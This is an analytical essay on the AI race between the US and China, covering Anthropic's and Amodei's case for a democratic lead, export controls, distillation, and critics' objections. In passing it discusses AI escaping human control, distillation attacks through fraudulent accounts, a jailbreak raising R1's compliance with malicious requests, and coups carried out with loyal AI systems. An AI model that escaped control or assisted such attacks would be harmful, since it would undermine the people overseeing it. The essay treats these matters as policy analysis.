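Denial was one measure among several in the 2024 essay, but here it became the decisive one, and the plan now had a deadline. About two weeks later, in a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic asked that the next summit make the need for democracies to keep the lead a central theme. When the Trump administration prepared to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*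 (2026).

One of his predictions has not held up. He thought R1 had appeared at a "crossover point", when several companies could briefly build good reasoning models, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as training became more expensive. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was closer to the closed frontier in December 2026 than R1 had been. Anthropic's explanation for this is the subject of its 2028 paper.

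### A lead that buys time for safety

Amodei, unlike Altman in his 2024 essay, gives the danger that AI might escape its makers' control as one of the main reasons to want a lead. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States and China were about level, neither could risk slowing down for safety. He considered the standard objection to American AI regulation, that China would jump ahead, "absolutely correct". But he argued that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be well ahead.

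Export controls appeal to him because they ease this trade-off. A country that accelerates to extend its lead has less time to be careful, but it can avoid this by slowing its rival instead. American companies could then agree on how to use the extra time, because one law can bind all of them, whereas he described relations between the United States and China as "Hobbesian international anarchy". He supported talks with Beijing but expected little from them unless someone produced compelling evidence that AI threatened everybody.

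*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is his fullest account of the dangers, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as an attempt to jar people who underestimate them. In it he turns the idea of a buffer into a general policy. Stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", he writes, since authoritarian countries would carry on. What he thinks possible is a "slight moderation". Democracies would deny China chips and chipmaking tools, and then "spend" the resulting lead on building powerful AI more carefully. (In September and November 2026 he went further and called for pacing, though the September essay still asked for measures to restrict China, as People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) indignantly reported.)

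Whether any of this can work depends on the size of the lead. Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead, but in late 2026 American models are only three or four months ahead of Chinese ones. On these figures, the United States' lead is far too small to use in the way Amodei described.

The lead is also temporary. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible, and that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he expects denial to work for "a few years", after which China will build its own chips. He thinks this is long enough because he expects powerful AI to arrive within that time. But denial alone cannot produce an eternal 1991. The coalition must either turn its head start into a self-reinforcing advantage or use the time to negotiate. In the ChinaTalk interview he favoured negotiation. He said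 that the plan wasn't just to crush America's adversaries, and that in the long run the world would need some international system for governing AI, which he hoped the United States would lead in setting up.

He also told ChinaTalk how China could share the benefits in the meantime. American companies would keep their models on their own servers and rent out access, so a Chinese laboratory could use one to design a cancer drug but would get no answer about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. This fits his stated aim, which is to prevent military dominance, not to withhold medicine. The arrangement would leave China dependent on a foreign supplier that could cut it off at any time. Anthropic has since barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models.

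### Two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published its own version of the argument, *2028*. It describes two scenarios for the year 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, the US government has acted on chips and distillation, and in the second it hasn't.

| | Democracies well ahead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Enforcement frustrates smuggling and the use of foreign data centres | Smuggling and offshore access continue, and Washington loosens its controls |
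| Gap between models | 12–24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Foreign markets | Chinese AI firms sell only to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | Democracies repair their systems before China has comparable tools | Chinese state hackers get into more critical infrastructure |
| Influence | Democracies set the rules and have leverage over Beijing | Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on its technology |

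Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States in the second scenario, but the scenario itself is milder. Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, and China gains ground by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. The gap is about the same as in December 2026, so the scenario mostly extends the present by two years, with more powerful AI. Anthropic is therefore mainly claiming that a gap of a few months, which the world has tolerated so far, will become dangerous.

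Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Even a short lead is useful here, because defenders can repair many flaws in a few months. The example is less relevant to military power in general, where a new capability also requires manufacturing and training before it has much effect.

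Anthropic also repeats the safety argument that labs in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and that governments hesitate to regulate them. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models.

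### How the lead is supposed to hold

Anthropic starts by observing that Chinese labs are only months behind despite a shortage of chips. It expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the small gap between models partly to the talent of Chinese researchers, but thinks two leaks make up for most of the chip shortage.

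Chinese labs buy or remotely use restricted chips despite export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper. Chinese labs also distill American models on a large scale, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

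Anthropic wants larger enforcement budgets, controls on foreign data centres, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. It also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, the government to punish them, and American labs to share information about them. Anthropic intends these measures to reinforce each other. Training a model on stolen answers takes computing power, so a lab with fewer chips gets less out of them.

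A feedback loop is then supposed to widen the lead. Labs with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, which let them do more with the same chips. As AI takes over more of the research, having the best model also gives a lab an advantage in developing the next one. Anthropic hopes that China won't match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead would also attract allies and scientists, who would help extend it.

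There is good evidence that the leaks exist, but not of how much they matter. Nobody knows how far behind DeepSeek or Moonshot would be without them, and Anthropic gives no calculation for its figure of 12 to 24 months. Amodei had earlier considered 24 months the largest feasible gap. Two months after the paper appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic, which had accused Moonshot of distillation, could take K3 as proof of how much the leaks help, but others could take it as proof that Chinese labs are simply good at making do with less. If Washington closed the leaks and Anthropic is right, the gap should widen within a year or two. If the gap stayed at a few months, that would suggest the feedback loop is weaker than Anthropic believes.

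The 2028 paper is more measured than some of Amodei's earlier remarks. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever achieved dominance in AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere". Anthropic now objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over model quality, adoption at home, spread abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It still considers model quality the most important of these.

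### A coalition with conditions of entry

Amodei's earlier texts mostly describe what the coalition would do to outsiders. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) adds what the members would owe each other. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would use compatible safety standards, so that a company wouldn't face a different test in every country, and might harmonise the approval of medicines so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner. They would defend each other with drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence, and cooperate if AI caused mass unemployment. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

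Every member would remain sovereign. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. Amodei still favors the carrot and stick of 2024, with membership becoming steadily more attractive and exclusion more of a disadvantage, but the conditions for entry are clearer. A candidate would have to change how it uses AI on its own people, and it is hard to imagine the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to that. In the January essay Amodei had also raised the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists, which would give an autocrat reason to doubt that the coalition meant to leave him in power.

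Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. In 2025, the largest lead he had thought possible was two years. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks on the scale he describes need rules that extend beyond any one bloc.

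### Limits on the democracies themselves

The plan would give democratic governments overwhelming military power, which they might misuse. In his 2024 essay, Amodei hardly discusses this risk and writes more about how AI could make courts fairer and public services better. By January 2026 he had ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

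Amodei reasons that repression has always needed many people, some of whom refuse to take part. AI could do the work of the soldiers and informers, and it might not refuse. This applies to elected governments as well as dictatorships. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

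He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate uses of AI. American law already forbids much domestic surveillance, but he doubts it covers everything AI makes possible. The government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but an AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' political loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

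He finds it harder to set limits on fully autonomous weapons and AI for military strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He worries most about too few "fingers on the button", where a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. In June 2026 he proposed more specific limits. Courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, possibly through an off switch that judges control, and neither the military nor the police should ever use them at home. The government should no longer be able to buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as good as the government's.

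These are serious constraints, and OpenAI's definition of "democratic AI" has nothing as precise. Amodei wants coalition members to have safeguards like these, but he presents them as ideas the United States should consider, and he says that American agencies can still legally buy the data. On a strict reading, the United States wouldn't yet qualify for the coalition it is meant to lead. The red line on surveillance is also only domestic, so it protects Americans from their own government but doesn't protect Germans or Indians from it. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

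### Denial before diffusion

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to keep advanced chips from China and to have other countries use American AI, but they differ over which matters more. OpenAI's programme expands the coalition by building in partner countries. Anthropic wants the coalition to keep essential equipment from its rivals first, because anything it builds is worth less if they have the same. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's 2028 paper also supports exporting American AI, but puts it after chip controls and measures against distillation.

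Amodei scorns the idea that America wins by selling its technology to everyone, including China. In his January essay he likened it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In June he wrote that the wish to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" came from treating AI like telecommunications, when it is more like nuclear weapons. Market share is a poor measure of success if he is right about how powerful AI will become, but if AI turns out to be closer to an ordinary industry, the customers America turns away could matter more than a lead of a few months.

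Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about countries that are neither democracies nor rivals. OpenAI wanted to loosen Biden's three-tier diffusion rule. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "a big supporter" of the rule, and pointed out that countries in the middle tier could already have many chips if the companies hosting them gave security guarantees. He preferred data centres to be in the United States or allied countries, because a government with divided loyalties could seize one and side with China. By January 2026 he had accepted that large data centres in less democratic countries might help democracies compete, though he still advised caution wherever the rule of law was weak. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner in OpenAI's plan, while under Amodei's it could eventually join the coalition if it gave up AI-powered repression.

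## The argument for a democratic lead, premise by premise

Altman and Amodei disagree about whom to admit to their coalitions and how much to build abroad, but both conclude that democracies should get well ahead of China in AI and stay there. Some people who have no patience with Amodei's worries about safety agree. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation that Transformer quotes, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The reasoning they share comes to something like this:

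1. Advanced AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China could gain that advantage first.
3. An authoritarian lead would be worse for the world than a democratic one.
4. Policy can widen the gap between American and Chinese AI.
5. A wider gap makes the world safer.

If all five premises are true, democracies should use policy to widen their lead over China. Each premise has a modest and a dramatic version. Politicians and executives tend to use the dramatic version, which is usually harder to defend.

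### A decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage would have to work even against rivals with nuclear weapons. The best reason to think AI could provide one is that it contributes to almost every other technology. A country whose AI does research faster could end up with better chips, medicines, materials and fighter jets. Anthropic expects a lead in frontier models to grow into a lead across all the technologies that matter for national security. It also thinks a government could start using a new AI capability in targeting or hacking within weeks, and reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

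Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, dispute nearly all of this in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They point out that the space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but no comparable event would end a competition in AI. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly. Anthropic also denies that there is a finish line, so on this point it is closer to its critics than to the White House, which promised in its 2025 action plan to win the race "just like we won the space race".

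Arbel and Tokson next object that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI was more secretive about o1, its first reasoning model, but its release in September 2024 showed every competitor that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. Progress by the leader can therefore speed up its followers. Arbel and Tokson doubt that an economic lead would last either, because AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on Facebook, and customers can switch to a cheaper model. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in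 technology.

Their last objection is nuclear deterrence, which the political scientist James Fearon examines more closely in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape the threat of retaliation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance overall, it would need a 99.99% chance on each target, and the defender could keep adding decoys.

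A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, so the chances of disabling each one would no longer be independent. Fearon expects a worried government to respond by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks more rigorously. A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders and could do the same with a small bomb.

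Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do for a weak country. Its economy is tiny compared with America's and it has thousands fewer warheads, yet it is quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI would make its owner much stronger in the first kind of conflict but would help it less in the second.

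Fearon's argument still allows for a lot of harm. He accepts that AI could help a country take land from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a nuclear power. It could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He admits he has no answer if AGI can brainwash a country's leaders.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI speeds up the development of its successors, a feedback loop Anthropic is counting on. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also expect a competitor to catch up soon after its own systems enter the same loop.

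They wrote in May 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other labs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models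 that Anthropic hasn't released.

This is evidence against diminishing returns setting in early, but it doesn't settle whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a follower reproduces each of the leader's advances after a delay of *d* months. The gap in ability is then roughly *d* times the leader's monthly rate of progress. If that rate doubles, a three-month delay produces the same gap that a six-month delay did before. If it keeps doubling, the gap keeps growing, even though the follower is never more than three months behind. A country could therefore gain a great deal from self-improving AI without increasing its lead in months. Arbel and Tokson overlook this possibility in their answer.

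So far, however, METR has measured roughly one doubling in the pace of progress. A three-month lead at twice the old pace is much smaller than the gap Amodei compares to the one between marines and medieval swordsmen. A gap that large would require several more doublings and a follower that couldn't copy the methods behind them.

Outsiders can't easily judge how hard those methods would be to copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that its methods would help competitors and that it can keep them secret for some time. This fits Arbel and Tokson's view that AI knowledge is easy to use once someone has it, but also suggests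 that some of that knowledge leaks slowly.

On present evidence, the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive is therefore weak when the rival is a nuclear power. The more modest claim, that a lead brings large economic and military benefits, is well supported.

### How China could come first

China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs close to the frontier. It also has plentiful cheap energy, which will matter more if electricity becomes the main limit on AI. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage difference can correspond to a lag of several months, as it does in Stanford's AI Index. Still, one important discovery in Beijing or Hangzhou could erase a lead that short, much as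 OpenAI erased Google's lead.

However, Chinese labs can be close behind without being about to overtake. A lab that relies on other companies' methods and model outputs has less left to copy as it nears the front. This is a problem for Anthropic, which largely attributes the small gap to distillation and loopholes in the chip controls. The better that explanation is, the less likely China is to come first. Even in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, the Chinese models are slightly worse. The premise also assumes that Beijing wants to reach AGI first, but China's official policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy.

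A more defensible claim is that China could get close enough to the frontier for its use of AI to matter a great deal. This is already true in hacking, where a model a few months old can still do serious damage.

### Whose lead would be worse

The case against an authoritarian lead is strongest on how a government treats its own people. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage, and China has exported such technology to other autocrats. Anthropic expects better AI to make such surveillance cheaper and more pervasive. A more general argument is that democracies can correct their mistakes. Voters can remove an elected government, and courts and newspapers can constrain it before then. If AI could make one government's power very hard to undo, it would be better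 for that power to belong to a government that could still lose an election.

How a state treats its own people only partly predicts how it behaves abroad. Political scientists commonly find that democracies almost never fight one another but fight non-democracies about as readily as other states do. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. China has also threatened Taiwan with force and built military bases on disputed islands in the South China Sea, and its hackers have broken into foreign governments' networks. This conduct is better evidence of what China would do with a lead in AI than its domestic repression is. The repression is still relevant, because a government that controls the press faces less opposition at home if it starts a war.

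Past conduct is an imperfect guide because rivals have constrained both the United States and China for most of their recent history. The nearest precedent for a decisive advantage is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States had already used the bomb on Japan, but it did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. That is mildly reassuring about how a democracy might behave with a large lead. But a monopoly may also achieve little, since the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe in those same years.

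The premise compares types of government, so it matters which countries count as democratic. Advocates of a coalition use at least three tests without always distinguishing them. The first is whether a country holds competitive elections, as India does. The second is whether courts, the press and civil liberties restrain the government between elections. India is a harder case by this test. In 2021 the American organisation Freedom House downgraded it to "partly free", and V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, reclassified it as an "electoral autocracy". The third is whether a country cooperates with the United States and keeps chips away from China. The United Arab Emirates can pass this test while failing the other two. The argument about correcting mistakes supports a coalition of countries that pass the second test, but the coalition OpenAI has been building relies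 largely on the third.

Even a strict test would leave open who could restrain the leading country. American courts and elections protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans. Fearon concludes that if AGI really gave its owner godlike powers, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough to trust "even one's own government" with them. He cites research on how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use a workforce of loyal AI systems to stage a coup. So the more decisive a country's advantage, the harder it is to predict its later behaviour from its present institutions.

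Private companies complicate the comparison further. *Techno-Federalism* (2025), a law review article, disputes the picture of a "battle of values" between liberal democracy and techno-autocracy. It argues that as national security has become central to AI, the technology industry has become a third regulatory force in the United States, alongside federal and state governments. An American lead would partly belong to unelected executives such as Altman and Amodei.

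A Toda Peace Institute article argues that a coalition that claims legitimacy because it is democratic weakens that claim when it writes rules for countries that had no say in them. The article contrasts this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. It adds that Amodei's plan treats developing countries mainly as recipients of benefits, although many are especially exposed to biological and cyber attacks. An excluded country could accept all this and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it might reasonably prefer that neither country have a large lead.

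### Chips, stealth aircraft and copied models

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, and Chinese firms have not matched them despite enormous state investment. In stealth aircraft, the American F-117 first flew in 1981, thirty years before China's J-20.

Arbel and Tokson accept these as the strongest counterexamples to their claim that knowledge leaks. They say such leads depend on factories, huge investments, and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. A complete set of blueprints would not give a country the specialised suppliers or experienced workforce. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, online access to models, and researchers who change jobs, and stolen model weights need only suitable hardware to run.

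Frontier AI depends on chips, which are hard to copy, and methods, which are easy to copy, so a policy that works on chips may do much less for models. To estimate how much less, suppose two countries use the same methods and devote the same share of their computing power to their best model. If the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and the leader's effective computing power (chips and efficiency together) grows *g*-fold a year, then the follower is ln *R* / ln *g* years behind.

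Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Amodei's figures from early 2025 put *g* at 40, which would leave China about eight months behind. If *g* were only 10, the lag would be just over a year, near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A larger chip advantage would increase the lag slowly. With 50 times as much compute and *g* at 40, it would be about 13 months. This rough calculation suggests that a chip advantage alone probably wouldn't produce a two-year lead while AI is progressing quickly. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret.

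Discovering better methods surely takes chips too, as Anthropic would counter, but a chip shortage doesn't stop Chinese labs from using American discoveries that have already leaked.

News reports from late 2026 give mixed evidence. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Seven weeks earlier, *China Daily* had reported the record low of 3%. The two figures measure different things, and Ahmed's describes a possible future gap.

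tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a better way to think about the gap. They separate the abilities Chinese labs owe to their own chips, talent and data from those they derive from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. Policy can only remove the American part. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to fix. If the American part turns out to be large, the gap could widen quickly once Washington and the labs act. If it is small, they will have spent a lot of effort for perhaps a few extra weeks.

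### The security dilemma

A large lead could make the world safer. Amodei argues that it would give the leader time for safety work, and Anthropic adds that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage in negotiations with Beijing. A rival that is hopelessly behind may also see little point in racing.

The standard worry about this kind of reasoning is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look offensive to another, the other responds in kind, and both end up less secure. For example, two states, A and B, might each be deciding whether to build a powerful military AI. The best outcome for each is that neither builds one, and the worst is that only the other does. The table scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

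| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| **A builds** | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, its expected score is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If A builds, its expected score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is greater than one half. Neither state wants to dominate the other, but if each thinks the other will probably build, both build and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back.

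Anything that makes a state look aggressive lowers *p*. Amodei's entente openly seeks "robust military superiority", and Chinese leaders can see that. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as evidence that the danger is real. Even with limited access to chips, China can build systems only months behind, so while the lead is growing it has both the means to respond and a reason to hurry. An advocate of the entente could answer that B's expectations hardly matter because it can't build without chips, but that would hold only if denying it chips worked completely.

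China also has nuclear weapons. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike might attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. The other contributors disagree about whether faster AI development would reduce or increase this danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that faster and more transparent development could be stabilising. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. Development in the United States is currently fast but not very transparent, since its labs keep their strongest models private.

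### A race that both sides can lose

The example above assumes that a state can control the military AI it builds. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay against the entente, rejects this assumption. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone crosses the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things and does little about whether they want bad things. He doesn't believe any company that claims to have a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company with such a plan would want its competitors to use it too.

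His objection changes the scores. Suppose that whenever either state builds, there is a probability *q* that the AI escapes control and both states get 0. A should now hold back whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *q*) / [2(1 + *q*)]. With no risk, this threshold is still one half. With a risk of 20%, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will hold back, and with a risk of 50% it needs one in six. If disaster is certain, A never gains by building. The scores are invented, but in general, the more both governments fear losing control of AI, the less they need to trust each other before holding back.

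Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that the only winning move is not to play. A reader of his essay replied that the winning move is actually an agreement. The example supports the reader, because if country A holds back and country B builds an AI that escapes, A loses too. Restraint protects nobody unless both countries practice it.

Amodei could accept most of this. He replies that *q* depends on who builds AGI and how carefully, and that a lead gives a lab time to be careful. Tegmark mainly criticizes the part of the entente that involves "scaling quickly", which raises *q*. His criticism has less force against export controls, which are also part of the entente.

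The bigger gap in Amodei's reply concerns what the leading country will do with its lead. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes this won't use a longer lead for safety work. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the broader pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to dominate AI. He argues that national security calls for stronger regulation. Amodei also wants regulation, so he and Abiri may agree on more than their attitudes to China suggest. But people who don't want regulation can also use the argument for a lead, as Andreessen did to oppose safety rules altogether.

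Tegmark's alternative is to build only "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and companies could not build AGI until they had shown in numbers that it was safe enough. The United States and China would later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. The plan would not need a treaty at the start, but each government would still want to know that the other was enforcing its rules. It has also become harder to decide what counts as a tool. A model that helps engineers write code is a tool by most definitions, but METR's findings suggest that such models are now speeding up the development of their successors.

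Much of the remaining disagreement is about which disaster is more likely or more permanent. Another reader of Tegmark's essay identified the crux as whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than an authoritarian government that lasts indefinitely. Someone who fears losing control most will see a Chinese and an American AGI as nearly the same threat, but a person more afraid of permanent dictatorship may accept a sizeable risk of losing control to avoid it.

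### Which premises the conclusion depends on

Even if the premise about a decisive advantage is false, democracies would still have reason to want a lead, because large ordinary advantages are worth having. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead would be beneficial. But governments would no longer have a case for putting that lead above almost everything else, and would have to weigh it against safety, trade and relations with China, as they do in other important industries. The argument for wanting a lead also doesn't require China to be about to come first, only that it could become a close and dangerous competitor.

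The conclusion depends on all three of the other claims. If an authoritarian lead would be no worse than a democratic one, there is no reason to take sides. If policy can't widen the gap, export controls impose costs and antagonise China without any benefit. And if a wider gap makes war or a loss of control more likely, the policy does more harm the more it widens the gap.

Of those three, the claim that policy can widen the gap is reasonably well supported for chips and uncertain for models. The claim that an authoritarian lead would be worse is well supported on domestic repression, but it becomes weaker as the lead grows, because no one could restrain a country with a decisive advantage. Those who believe most firmly in a decisive advantage therefore have the most reason to worry about an American one. The claim that a wider gap makes the world safer is the weakest, because it depends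 on the leader slowing down once ahead, and nothing in Altman's coalition or Amodei's entente would oblige the US government to do so.

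## What Chinese AI founders and Chinese policy say

The race narrative is partly a claim about China. If Chinese labs and officials aren't pursuing AGI, or don't expect it to give one country lasting dominance, the United States has less reason to hurry. Several Chinese founders do want AGI, and some take obvious pride in their country's progress. But they don't usually present AI as a contest between political systems, and government policy focuses on using AI in the economy. Both the companies and the government have become more ambitious in 2026.

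### From follower to contributor

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. He rarely gives interviews, but in July 2024 he spoke to the Chinese business outlet Waves, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He complained that for more than thirty years Chinese technology companies had made money from applications and left invention to others. They had waited for better hardware and software to turn up every 18 months, he said, and were now treating progress in AI the same way. He wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He said people often spoke of a gap of a year or two with the United States, "but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and that unless this changed, China would always be a follower.

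This is a kind of nationalism, but Liang aims his criticism at Chinese companies. He credits Western engineers with the progress that China had taken for granted, and he thinks Nvidia leads because the Western industry works together and plans the next generation of technology. He thinks Chinese chipmakers struggled because they had no such community. He did object to one American policy, the ban on advanced chips, and said that it was a problem for DeepSeek but that money never had been.

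Other founders also mix pride and modesty. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate in Pittsburgh and then turned down a senior job at Apple to return to China. InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026) quotes his explanation that China had spent decades building the world's best system for training talent. Tang Jie, who taught Yang at Tsinghua University and later founded Zhipu, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, said in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in June 2025 that his company's chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei made up for this by using better mathematics and linking many chips together.

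Liang spoke again in May 2026, for nearly four hours, at a closed meeting with investors, and a transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅网 published the long version as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which warns that software transcribed the recording, that nobody separated the speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. However, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. It is therefore good evidence of Liang's general views but weaker evidence for specific numbers.

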